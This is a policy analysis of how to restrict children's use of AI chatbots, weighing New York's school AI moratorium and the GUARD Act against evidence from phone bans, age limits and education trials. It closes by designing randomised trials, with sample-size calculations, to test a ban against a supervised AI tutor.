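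Findings about people who stop using one product apply to another only if both do harm in the same way. A phone harms a pupil's learning mainly by distracting her in class, and an open chatbot harms it by doing her practice for her. The main worry about a companion chatbot is that she becomes attached to it. The pouch study suggests that phone distraction was barely lowering American pupils' state test scores, unless laptops replaced phones as the distraction. Copying answers from a chatbot could still be harming their learning a lot, as the losses in the Turkish maths trial suggest.

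A rule also has to apply where children use AI. Pupils do most of their homework outside school, and most of those who use AI have it on their own devices. A school cannot stop a girl from talking to a companion chatbot at midnight, but it can decide whether pupils use an AI tutor that a teacher runs in class. Illingworth concludes that a school ban removes the AI use that teachers can see. It stops nearly all supervised use, where the trials are most encouraging, and an unknown share of unsupervised use, where the evidence is worst.

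Limits on AI use are also harder to enforce. Age limits on alcohol work partly because a shop can lose its licence, and a teacher can see a phone on a desk, but nobody sees a boy paste an essay question into ChatGPT in his bedroom. Even in school, blocking a list of chatbots isn't enough. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, notes in *Why Social Media and AI Chatbot Bans for Kids Are Bad Policy*, the text of evidence to a Senate committee, that the same models now power features of Google search, Microsoft Office and Apple's operating systems. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that some predictive text in emails uses generative AI, and he expects districts to keep meeting odd cases their policies didn't consider. Companion services are easier to identify than features in a word processor, and regulators can fine the large ones.

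The effect of a restriction also depends on what children do instead. A pupil who loses ChatGPT might do the work herself or copy it from something else. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former maths teacher, recalls that years before ChatGPT, pupils were photographing maths problems with an app called Photomath, which gave them the answer and every step they needed to write down. Bursztyn and colleagues think teenagers in Australia stayed on banned social media because their friends were there. That probably doesn't apply to companion chatbots, which work just as well if none of a teenager's friends use them, but her attachment to the chatbot may be just as strong a reason to stay.

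An age limit is easier to justify when children give up little. Ambrose rejects comparisons with alcohol and tobacco because every brand of those products harms children, while chatbots differ from one another. This is a good objection to having one rule for every chatbot, but it doesn't apply to an age limit on chatbots that flirt with 13-year-olds. Those may be harmful even if ChatGPT is useful for biology homework.

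Some harms are also easier to undo than others, and a suicide cannot be undone at all. A pupil who copied her algebra homework for a year can practise later, though nobody has measured how fully she would catch up. A year without an AI tutor is probably the easiest loss to make up, since the tutor will still exist next year and will probably be better.

The table applies these six tests (the type of harm, the place, enforcement, substitution, lost benefits and reversibility) to three uses of AI. Each cell gives a judgment of how well the findings carry over and the main reason for it.

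| Evidence | Homework with an open chatbot | Supervised tutor in class | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| School phone bans | Weak: different harm, and the rule ends with the school day | Partial: same place and same teachers, but a ban also removes help | Weak: different harm, and the rule ends with the school day |
| Age limits on social media and games | Partial: same ways round an age check, but AI is also in search and office software | None: the school chooses the tool | Strong on how children respond, weak on what they gain by stopping |
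| Sex, drug and alcohol lessons | Partial: practice worked better than facts, but copying homework pays off at once | Partial: teaching safer use rarely led to more use, but a lesson doesn't supply the product | Partial: rehearsing difficult situations may help, but those lessons were about dealing with people |
| Drinking and smoking ages | Weak: no shop to inspect, and AI has good uses | Weak: pupils would lose a useful tool | Partial: a limit that many people break can still help if sellers face penalties |
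| Graduated driving licences | Partial: nearly everyone will use AI, but the harm comes from skipped work, not inexperience | Partial: supervised practice comes first, but it may not improve later use | Weak: children don't need to learn to use one |
| Trials of AI tools and AI lessons | Strong for older pupils, with little on younger ones | Strong where a teacher leads, but the trials are few and short | None: different harm |
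| Studies of companion chatbots | None | None | Direct, but they show that harm occurs and not how often |

Trials have measured how an open chatbot affects pupils' exam marks, but not how a school's policy changes what pupils do at home. Better-chosen findings from other fields can't fill this gap in the evidence on homework.

### A ban or a guarded tutor: an illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that gap. The exam results in it come from the Turkish trial, and the other figures are made up. In that trial, pupils with an open chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils without AI, while pupils with a guarded tutor did about as well.

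Suppose a school can either ban AI or offer a guarded tutor, and some pupils will still use an open chatbot for homework under either policy. If each of those pupils loses 17% and nobody else loses anything, the average loss is 17% multiplied by the share of pupils who use an open chatbot. The better policy is then whichever leaves fewer pupils using one at home.

| Invented scenario | *u* (ban) | *v* (tutor) | Loss with ban | Loss with tutor |
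|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor draws pupils away from ChatGPT | 50% | 35% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| The tutor makes no difference at home | 50% | 50% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| The tutor makes AI seem acceptable | 50% | 65% | 8.5% | 11.1% |

Nobody has measured *u* − *v*. Common Sense Media's spring survey implies that about 44% of American teenagers get schoolwork answers from AI in some form, which is a rough starting point. A ban presumably lowers that figure, but nobody knows by how much.

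It isn't clear whether *u* or *v* would be larger. A pupil who gets help from the school's tutor may not need ChatGPT, but she may also tire of the tutor's questions and open ChatGPT anyway, or take the tutor as a sign that AI is fine. Evidence from other fields points both ways. Comprehensive sex education did not lead to more sex, which suggests that *v* would not be much higher than *u*. But Australian adolescents whose parents gave them alcohol had twice the odds of getting it from someone else a year later, and offering a tutor is more like giving children alcohol than teaching them about it. Those parents may have been responding to children who already drank, so this evidence is weak.

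The calculation also assumes that the tutor does not improve learning. That was true in Turkey, where the loss was 0.19 SD, but pupils in Sierra Leone who used a tutor in lessons gained 0.26 SD. If the tutor raises scores by *g*, the ban is better only if *v* exceeds *u* by more than *g*/0.19. For a gain of 0.05 SD, the gap must exceed 26 percentage points. For the Sierra Leone gain, the ban would be worse even if every pupil with a tutor copied at home and none did under the ban.

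The size of the harm matters just as much. The Chinese homework study estimated a loss of 0.84 SD in maths. If that is right, a tutor that raises scores by 0.05 SD does more harm than good once it leads an extra 6% of pupils to copy at home.

Pupils who keep using ChatGPT under a ban are also likely to be those most inclined to copy from it, so each may lose more than 17%. The two policies could then have different effects even if *u* and *v* were equal.

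### The case for restriction

Mayor Zohran Mamdani puts the burden of proof on AI companies. He told reporters that he had not yet seen any studies showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from those sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Parents make a similar complaint in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026), saying that schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology.

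A Google team ran the trial in Sierra Leone, which had the best result for pupils in grades 7 and 8, and Google also worked on the British study of AI tutoring. Google's involvement is a reason to want an independent repeat, but not to ignore a randomised trial. For young children, evidence of harm is as thin as evidence of benefit. No randomised trial of AI in schoolwork seems to have involved children under ten, and in the American maths records, 5th graders' working times did not detectably change after ChatGPT arrived.

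There is little evidence either way, so the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. A mistaken moratorium would keep a seven-year-old from a tool that nobody has shown she needs for a year, while letting her use AI freely could mean she reaches algebra without being able to do arithmetic. A pause is therefore easy to defend in the early grades, but harder in grades 7 and 8, where some evidence supports supervised AI tutoring.

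Kamar Samuels, the schools chancellor, argues that AI is likely to harm learning because children learn by struggling with hard problems, as when a first grader sounds out a word or an eighth grader works out the value of *x*. The Turkish and Chinese results support him when AI does the work for the child. But the moratorium also covers tools that leave the work to the child, such as Amira, a reading tutor whose AI city officials said they would turn off. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking into AI programs to learn to read. A child who reads aloud to a program still has to sound out the words. Privacy is a better objection, since Haimson's petition says Amira collects recordings of pupils' voices without asking their parents.

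Most copying happens where the moratorium doesn't apply. When a reporter asked about cheating at home, Samuels said that the city would help teachers deal with it and that conversations with parents matter, as they had after the phone ban. Norms at home may well shift, as they did in Australia after the social media law, though children's use there fell only slightly.

Pupils will also get little teaching about AI. Hidalgo (2026) points out in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that the city announced AI lessons only for high schools, although the NYC Mayor's Office quotes a council member praising the plan for teaching AI literacy in the lower grades too. A 12-year-old who already uses ChatGPT at home could therefore wait two years for a first lesson about it.

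#### Is the pause reversible?

Mamdani calls the moratorium "a finite one-year policy". Parents wanted two years, but he said that one year gives the city time to evaluate the results, and that it would then extend or amend the rule as needed. New York blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and was ready to embrace it about four months later. A reversal may be harder now. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback, and some campaigners want the next policy to restrict high school pupils more tightly.

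A temporary ban is more useful if the city learns something from it. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so they have no baseline. Every school also stopped on the same day, which leaves no comparison group within the city. Campaigners themselves complain that the policy lacks measures for judging AI tools. By next summer the city may know how its five high school pilots went but not how the moratorium affected 6th graders.

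The petition's comparison with phones doesn't help much either. The pouch study suggests that if New York had banned phones ten years earlier, test scores would be about the same, though teachers' jobs might have been easier.

A pause could instead change the products. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that she hopes a pause will give people time to work out how to build safe AI for schools. She thinks nobody is close to doing that. New York is a large customer, so companies have a reason to try.

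#### Do imperfect rules still help?

Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that it is "a lazy argument" to say AI is everywhere, so schools shouldn't try to ban it. In the Common Sense Media report *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about age checks, noting that people under 21 have always used fake IDs, but bouncers still check at the door.

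The U.S. drinking age saves lives even though young people often break it, which supports the case for restrictions. Australia's social media limit has so far reduced use much less. An imperfect rule is worth having only if it reduces use enough to matter, and nobody knows whether school AI blocks do.

#### The GUARD Act's sponsors

The case for precaution is strongest for companion chatbots, because the worst outcome is a child's death. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that Congress must act before more children are hurt. The sponsors overstate how common the problem is. Senator Chris Murphy says nearly 70% of teenagers are turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship", but the figure is probably Common Sense Media's 72%, which includes some use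 of ordinary chatbots.

The argument for acting early doesn't depend on that number, but it isn't a reason for Congress to bar the whole product instead of its dangerous features. Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act's main sponsor, wants "bright-line rules", which would be valuable because companies can more easily work out who is under 18 than what counts as flattery. Flattery is one of the tests they will face in New York under a law that Governor Hochul signed in October and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the GUARD Act's own line isn't very clear. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes the banned products as companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions". A general chatbot that comforts a crying 15-year-old arguably does that. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill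 that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups also find the bill's language too broad.

### The case against restriction

#### Lost benefits

Geist argues that banning children from chatbots would be worse than banning them from social media on every relevant factor, partly because AI has demonstrated benefits for education. *Beyond the Screen*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the GUARD Act, lists some of these benefits. In one study of 194 university physics students, the median test score was 4.5 with an AI tutor and 3.5 in an active-learning class, and the AI group spent less time. The think tank also cites the British study in which pupils did slightly better after help from AI than after help from a human tutor.

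Neither result shows that a 13-year-old learns more with a chatbot at home. The physics students were adults, and in the British study a human tutor checked every message before a pupil saw it. The benefits are real in some settings, but they come mostly from use that a teacher could supervise.

The GUARD Act would also still allow most of that use. R Street describes the bill as an outright ban on personalised chatbots for minors, but Medill News Service reports that it would ban companion chatbots and not ordinary ones. So R Street's examples of homework help and career planning are stronger arguments against Los Angeles's blanket rule, or against a company that responds to the bill by shutting out everyone under 18, than against the bill itself.

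Some critics worry less about school results than about work. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a group that opposes the bill, told Medill that a generation without these tools would lack the skills to use them. Fortune (2026) notes that a federal order of April 2025 treats early AI teaching as important to economic competitiveness. There is little evidence that children need to start early to gain these skills. Chatbots respond to ordinary language, and a ten-year-old who learns this year's tools won't start work until the 2030s. Ohio's drivers who waited until 18 did crash more often, but they had skipped supervised practice in a skill that takes months to learn, and nobody has shown that using AI requires similar practice.

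Ambrose makes a stronger point about emotional support. Chatbots are available at any hour, and a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million people in the United States. The shortage is evidence that people need support, but not that chatbots meet that need.

#### Unequal access

R Street fears that bans will widen the gap between rich and poor, because wealthy families can still pay for private help. It also says that AI teaching is spreading faster in schools with richer pupils, while teachers in poorer schools have less training and less time to learn new tools.

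This argument assumes that AI helps the pupils who have it. If a wealthy child's extra access is an AI tutor she uses with her mother beside her, she probably gains from it. If it is ChatGPT doing her homework, the Chinese study suggests that she loses, and that strong pupils lose most. According to Pew figures quoted by Illingworth, 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers in the United States had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in late 2024, compared with 22% of white teenagers. If most users were getting answers from it, the higher use among Black and Hispanic teenagers could widen the gap in learning.

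Illingworth opposes bans but gives a fair argument for them. A ban covers every child, while a careful policy for each tool depends on a confident teacher. R Street's point about undertrained teachers supports this argument, so supervised access would probably work worst in the poorest schools, just as police officers teaching D.A.R.E. got weaker results than university-run drug programmes.

The argument is strongest for pupils with disabilities. A blind pupil who hears a description of a diagram still has to understand the diagram, so the AI isn't doing her schoolwork. New York exempts this kind of technology, and an official gave the example of software that tracks a pupil's eyes so that he can type. The argument is less clear for tools that summarise complex texts for dyslexic pupils, which R Street praises. They make sense in a history lesson, where the aim is to understand the Cuban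 missile crisis, but in an English lesson on how to summarise, they do the exercise for the pupil.

#### Privacy

Geist says that chatbot age limits would force all Canadians to prove their age to a growing number of services, and that what people type into a chatbot is closer to a private message than a public post. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill that people might no longer be able to ask anonymously about a sensitive medical problem. Senator Alejandro Padilla supports the GUARD Act but wants to improve its age checks.

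These are serious objections to national age limits but not to school blocks, because a school already knows how old its pupils are. In schools, privacy is an argument for restriction, because a district has to assess what each company does with children's data. Illingworth points out that hundreds of these products exist and that they change every month. A district that can't afford lawyers to assess them may have no lawful option but to block them.

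Ambrose suggests replacing age checks with a "child flag" that parents would switch on once, when setting up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would then have to check for it. Fazlullah and colleagues report that California passed a similar law in October 2025 with support from Google and Meta. The flag needs no identity documents, but it fails when a child borrows an adult's tablet, as many young Australians did with adults' accounts. It also depends on parents switching it on. When schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland invited parents to an evening about alcohol, fewer than one in ten came. Switching on a flag takes much less effort than attending an evening event, so uptake should be higher.

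#### Teaching instead

Critics of bans generally want more AI literacy teaching instead, but trials offer only modest support for it. A two-hour workshop in France made pupils question a chatbot's answers more, but the researchers tested them only two days later. Ambrose writes that children's reasoning about long-term consequences isn't fully developed until about 15 or 16, and recommends parental controls until then. This supports starting lessons early but not relying on them at 11. Fazlullah and colleagues call digital literacy essential but think the products are too persuasive for lessons to be enough, so they want legal limits as well.

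In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues criticize the plan for treating young people as objects of protection. At 16 they can legally consent to sex and to medical treatment, but under the plan they couldn't role-play a romance with a chatbot until 18. The young people who worked with these Oxford researchers also rejected the idea that attachment to AI reflects their lives. They worried instead that many of them confide in AI because it feels less risky than telling a teacher, parent or doctor.

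But those co-researchers were 16 to 24 and had volunteered to advise on research. In the American experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds, the children who preferred the chatbot that acted like a friend were more anxious than the others. A confident 20-year-old is a poor guide to what a lonely 12-year-old will do. The comparison with the age of consent is stronger, but it overlooks that a chatbot, unlike a 17-year-old's girlfriend, has a company behind it that earns more the longer he keeps talking.

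## What to measure, and how to test a restriction against a taught alternative

Whether a school ban on AI works better than an AI tutor with safeguards depends largely on how many pupils copy homework from an unrestricted chatbot under each policy, and nobody has counted them. A large district could find out by randomly assigning schools either to keep AI out or to teach pupils to use it under supervision, provided the trial measured the right things.

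### The outcomes in causal order

A restriction helps a pupil only if she uses AI less, does something better instead, and learns more or feels better as a result. If researchers find no change in learning or well-being, the result is hard to interpret unless they also measured the earlier steps. The table lists these steps first and side effects last.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
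|---|---|---|
| AI use at school | Records from the school network and pupils' accounts | What the rule says |
| AI use at home | Phone records, anonymous surveys, time spent on homework problems | The number of accounts |
| Substitution | Asking pupils how they did last night's homework | Use of the banned product alone |
| Unaided performance | Closed-book tests, repeated after a year or more | Homework marks |
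| Skill in using AI | Watching pupils work with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong | Pupils' ratings of their own skill |
| Well-being | Validated questionnaires before and after | Asking whether the rule has helped |
| Serious harms | Hospital and death records | Lawsuits and news reports |
| Help-seeking and parents' awareness | Asking parent and child separately | Asking only the parent |
| Discipline | Warnings, confiscations and cheating accusations as well as suspensions | Suspensions alone |

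Researchers should also compare these outcomes between groups such as low and high achievers, and name the groups before they see any results. A policy can leave the average unchanged while helping some pupils and hurting others.

### Use at school and at home

Use at school is the easiest outcome to measure, because a district's network can log every request to an AI service, including blocked ones. New York especially needs these logs because, days before term began, Chalkbeat reported that it was still unclear which tools the ban would affect. If few 6th graders were using generative AI in class anyway, the moratorium can't have done them much good or harm there.

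Home use is much harder to measure. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, is trying to record phone use directly in its two-year study of the social media age limit. According to its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Methodology Report* (2026), eSafety offered phone tracking to 3,036 children. Of these, 940 agreed and had their parents' consent, 318 installed the tracker, and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. Those 127 are unlikely to be typical, since children who want to hide how they use their phones have little reason to volunteer.

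The tracker also doesn't record websites, because they could reveal a child's identity. A girl who deletes the TikTok app and watches TikTok in her browser would appear to have stopped. The problem would be worse with chatbots, which work just as well in a browser.

In their study of the Australian law, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) are using a less intrusive method, described in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*. Adolescents upload screenshots of their phones' weekly reports, which show the time they spent on their most-used apps. More families would probably agree to this, but it misses laptop use and can't distinguish a student who asked ChatGPT to explain a proof from one who copied a proof from it.

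Homework software can help with that last problem. The study of American maths records compared word problems with graph problems and detected a change in how pupils worked, without asking them anything. A district could run the same comparison in schools with and without a ban.

Surveys are cheaper, but pupils at a school with a ban have more reason to lie about using AI, which would make the ban look more effective than it is. A list experiment reduces this problem. Researchers give half the pupils, chosen at random, a list of four homework habits and ask only how many apply to them. The other half get the same list plus "handed in an answer written by AI". If the first half average 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% of pupils have handed in an AI answer, and nobody has had to admit it. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so it needs more pupils.

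### Unaided performance, now and later

Homework marks measure the pupil and the chatbot together, as the Turkish maths trial showed. If a district used homework marks to compare a ban with an AI tutor, the error would nearly always favour the schools that allowed AI. Both groups should sit the same closed-book test, and the markers should not know which group a pupil was in.

A single test at the end of the first year is not enough. Scores in the Florida phone study rose only in the second year, so a researcher who stopped after twelve months would have concluded that the ban did more harm than good. The entrance exam losses in the Chinese homework study also took time to appear. The effects of lessons can fade, as those of D.A.R.E. seem to have done.

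A better plan would measure pupils' AI use every few months and their test scores at the end of the first and second years. A final measurement a year after the policy ends would show whether pupils who had waited for AI caught up with the others, and whether pupils who had lessons kept their habits.

Chatbots will change during a two-year trial, so researchers should record which model each school used and publish early results as they arrive. Findings about how well a particular tutor explains algebra will go out of date quickly, but the trial would still be useful because findings about whether 13-year-olds obey a rule at home probably won't.

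### Skill in using AI and the PISA 2029 test

Critics of bans worry that pupils kept away from AI will be bad at using it. Testing this requires a measure of skill, and the French workshop study has a good one, since it recorded how pupils handled good and poor prompts.

The first internationally comparable scores for media and AI literacy will come from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Each round adds a special subject, and the OECD says this will be the one for 2029. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the test, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part.

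*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. The draft has five parts: acting ethically, finding and using digital content, analysing and evaluating it, working with others online, and creating things. The experts recommend spending half the time on analysis and creation. In one proposed task, pupils check a source by looking at what other websites say about it. In another, they decide when they would use a chatbot. Longer tasks would give pupils a simulated browser and chat tool, and a questionnaire could ask about their attitudes to AI and what school has taught them about it.

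The test should therefore show whether 15-year-olds can judge what they see online, and whether those who had more AI lessons do better. It will show much less about how they do their homework. The draft includes simulations because pupils may answer short questions about an abstract situation differently from how they would behave in it. But pupils in a simulation still know they are taking a test, and they have no homework due the next morning.

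The scores also won't show what a ban does, because there is no earlier round of the same test to compare them with, and countries that teach AI differ in many other ways. In OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), the director of PISA reports that higher-performing students in the 2025 round tend to be those who don't use AI. From that correlation alone, we can't tell whether AI lowers scores or struggling pupils are more likely to use it.

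The results will also come too late for current decisions. The main results of the 2025 round came out in September 2026, but the full results of its special assessment are not due until May 2027 (OECD, 2026). On the same schedule, the AI scores would arrive in spring 2031, about four years after New York has to decide about its moratorium in 2027.

### Well-being, serious harms and secrecy

For well-being, researchers should use questionnaires already tested on adolescents, so that they can compare results across studies. Bilston and colleagues chose standard scales for anxiety, depression and general well-being, which ask about the past two weeks. They also send adolescents three short surveys a day for five days at each stage of the study. Such frequent surveys would be particularly useful for studying companion chatbots, because they could show whether an adolescent felt lonely before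 opening the app or only afterwards.

The average effect may be tiny. To detect an average gain of 0.02 SD, about the most that Australia's law could have produced in its first three months, a trial would need about 39,000 children in each group. A trial of heavy users of companion chatbots could be far smaller. If half of them stopped and those who stopped gained 0.2 SD each, the average gain would be 0.1 SD, and about 1,600 children per group would be enough.

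Serious harms are rarer still. If one child in 10,000 suffers a particular harm each year and a rule halves that number, a trial would need about 470,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even before allowing for similarities among pupils at the same school. About 47 cases would be expected without the rule and 24 with it. The trial would need slightly more children than the roughly 900,000 in New York City's school system.

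Researchers can get around this by using records for whole states over several years, as the drinking-age researchers did with death certificates. They can also count more common warning signs. If one child in 100 has a conversation in which a chatbot responds badly to talk of self-harm, a trial with about 4,700 children in each group could detect a halving of that rate. But fewer bad conversations would mean fewer deaths only if the conversations contribute to the deaths, which nobody has established.

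A rule that reduces use slightly but makes children more secretive could leave them less safe. To detect this, a study should ask the parent and child separately whether the child uses the product, as eSafety does, and compare their answers. It should also ask children whether they told an adult the last time something online upset them. eSafety warns that a parent may be in the room while the child answers, so some children will not tell the truth.

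### What to copy from the Australian evaluation

eSafety's study is the best model available for planning an evaluation of an AI restriction, though not for proving that one worked. It began with a theory of change, a written account of how the law is supposed to help. Platforms remove accounts, children spend less time on the platforms and see less harmful material, and they then sleep better, bully less and feel better. The theory also lists what has to go right, such as platforms complying and parents having time to help, and what might go wrong, such as children moving to less regulated services.

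This lets researchers see which step failed when results are disappointing. New York could write a similar account in an afternoon, starting with the tools pupils used before the ban.

eSafety also plans to link children's survey answers to their national test results and to records of medical care and prescriptions. Here too, participation is low, with only 443 families completing the forms for test results and 283 for medical records. Many others were interested but never filled in the extra form. A school district has an advantage here because it already holds its pupils' test scores and attendance records.

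The Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) began with 4,121 pairs of parents and children and is expected to have 450 to 560 in its last survey, two years after the law took effect. It estimates that 78% of the families recruited by random selection will still be taking part by then, but only 8% of those from panels that people join themselves. The final sample will therefore be small but better than its size suggests, because randomly selected families will make up a much larger share of it.

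The more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. eSafety plans to compare children who follow the restrictions with those who don't, but families who comply probably differ in other ways. The sample will also be small. If 500 children remain in the study and 13% of them have lost all their accounts, the same share as at three months, the comparison would be between 65 children and 435, and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 SD or more. eSafety itself expects "stronger evidence of contribution than definitive evidence of attribution".

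The study also has smaller problems. eSafety is evaluating a law that it enforces, though its academic partners can publish without its approval. The study lasts two years, but eSafety says some effects may take five to ten years to appear. The final report is due in early 2028, but the government's review of the law is due to begin in 2027, according to eSafety.

The study by Bilston and colleagues shows how easily planning for dropouts can go wrong. They calculated that they needed 321 adolescents and expected to lose 30%, so they aimed for 417. But losing 30% of 417 leaves 292, so they should have aimed for about 459. In fact 375 matched pairs started, and losing 30% of those would leave about 263. Even then, the smallest effect the study could detect would be only about 10% larger than planned.

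### Comparing 8th and 9th grade in New York

Comparing 8th graders with 9th graders would be a poor test of New York's moratorium, which stops at the end of 8th grade, because other things change at the same time. Pupils who move to 9th grade usually get a new school, new teachers and harder work. The recommended limits on screen time also stop at that point, and the compulsory AI lessons begin.

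The two grades also differ little in their use of AI at school, because few high school pupils will be in a pilot. Comparing the gap between the grades with the same gap in earlier years would remove the usual effects of starting high school, but not the effects of the screen limits and the lessons, which began in the same September as the moratorium.

### Choosing pilot classes by lottery

The high school pilots offer a much better opportunity. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, any high school can apply for any of the five pilots, and the city reviews each application separately. The city says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan". The city's software approval process currently checks privacy and security but not whether a tool helps pupils learn, so the pilots are the city's main chance to find out.

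If officials approve the best applications, the pilot schools will probably be better organised ones whose pupils would have done well anyway. The city could instead check which schools are eligible, ask each to name ten suitable classes, and draw lots to choose five to use the tool this year. The other five would get it next year, and until then should spend the same time on ordinary practice, so that researchers don't mistake the benefit of extra work for an effect of the tool.

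Pilot pupils also take a longer course in AI literacy, so unless the other classes take it too, the trial will measure the combined effect of the course and the tool. If a teacher has classes with and without the tool, she will bring some of what she learns from it to the classes without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

Some parents and teachers would object to a lottery. AIM for NYC's petition *Cancel High School A.I. "Pilots"!* argues that high school pupils "are not guinea pigs for big tech". That is an objection to the pilots themselves. A lottery would not increase the number of pupils using AI tools, and parents could still refuse. Without a comparison group, pupils in the pilots would still be part of an experiment, but nobody could learn much from it.

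### Lifting the moratorium in stages

The lottery for pilot classes would show whether supervised tools help teenagers, but not whether 11-year-olds are better off with a ban. To test the ban, the city would need some middle schools to keep the moratorium while others replace it with a taught alternative that combines lessons, practice, and a teacher-supervised AI tutor with safeguards.

If New York decides to relax the rule, it could test the change at little cost by letting a third of its middle schools switch in September 2027, a third in 2028 and a third in 2029, in an order set by lottery. Screen limits and marking rules would stay the same everywhere, so they could not explain a difference between schools. The last group would provide a comparison for two full years. If principals chose their own dates, the most energetic would probably go first, and it would be hard to separate the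 effect of the change from the effect of the principal. The early phone studies had the same kind of problem.

In a staggered rollout, the comparison ends once every school has changed. After two years, only the first and last thirds of schools can be compared, so the city would need 50% more schools than in a simple two-group trial of the same length.

### How many schools a trial needs

A trial with two equal groups needs roughly 4 × *V* × (2.8/*d*)² schools in total, where *d* is the smallest effect the trial should detect, in SD. *V* is the variance in schools' average scores that remains after allowing for pupils' earlier results. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d* at the usual significance level.

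Suppose that differences between schools account for 15% of the variation in scores, and that earlier results explain 80% of those differences and half of the differences between pupils at the same school. With 100 pupils tested per school, *V* is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.5/100, or about 0.034. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD then takes 4 × 0.034 × (2.8/0.05)², or about 430 schools.

Testing 200 pupils in each school instead of 100 would reduce the number of schools needed by only about 25. Using earlier scores helps much more, since the same trial would need about 2,000 schools without them.

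The same formula works for the other designs. For classes, the table assumes 25 pupils per class and a *V* of 0.05. For the share of pupils who use an open chatbot at home, it assumes that about half do and that differences between schools account for 5% of the variation.

| What the trial compares | Smallest difference it can detect | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, ban against taught alternative | 0.10 SD | 107 schools |
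| Test scores, ban against taught alternative | 0.05 SD | 430 schools |
| Test scores, pilot classes against others | 0.10 SD | 160 classes per tool |
| Test scores, pilot classes against others | 0.05 SD | 630 classes per tool |
| Home use of an open chatbot | 10 percentage points | 47 schools |
| Home use of an open chatbot | 5 percentage points | 190 schools |

The pilots are big enough to detect small gains. With 25 pupils per class, 50,000 places would fill 2,000 classes, or 400 for each of the five tools if they were equally popular. Adding 400 comparison classes per tool would let the city detect gains below 0.05 SD. It needs this precision because 15 minutes a week is only about nine hours over a school year, and so little use is unlikely to produce gains as large as the 0.26 SD in Sierra Leone.

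The city could also test four combinations: a ban only, lessons only, both, and neither. This design would efficiently measure the average effect of each policy. But comparing ban-only schools with lessons-only schools would use just half of the sample, so detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 850 schools in total. Finding out whether lessons work better when pupils also have access to AI would take about 1,700.

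Even 430 schools might be too few to show which policy is better from test scores alone. Suppose the share of pupils who copy from a chatbot at home is 15 percentage points higher under one policy than under the other. If each extra pupil who copies loses 0.19 SD, as in Turkey, the average difference is about 0.03 SD, which would take about 1,200 schools to detect. If each loses 0.84 SD, as the Chinese study estimated for maths, the difference is about 0.13 SD, and 107 schools would be enough.

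Measuring home use directly requires a far smaller study. About 20 schools would be enough to detect the same 15-point difference in copying if pupils answered honestly, and researchers could then combine the measured difference with estimates of how much copying harms each pupil. A district much smaller than New York could do this and have a first answer within a year.
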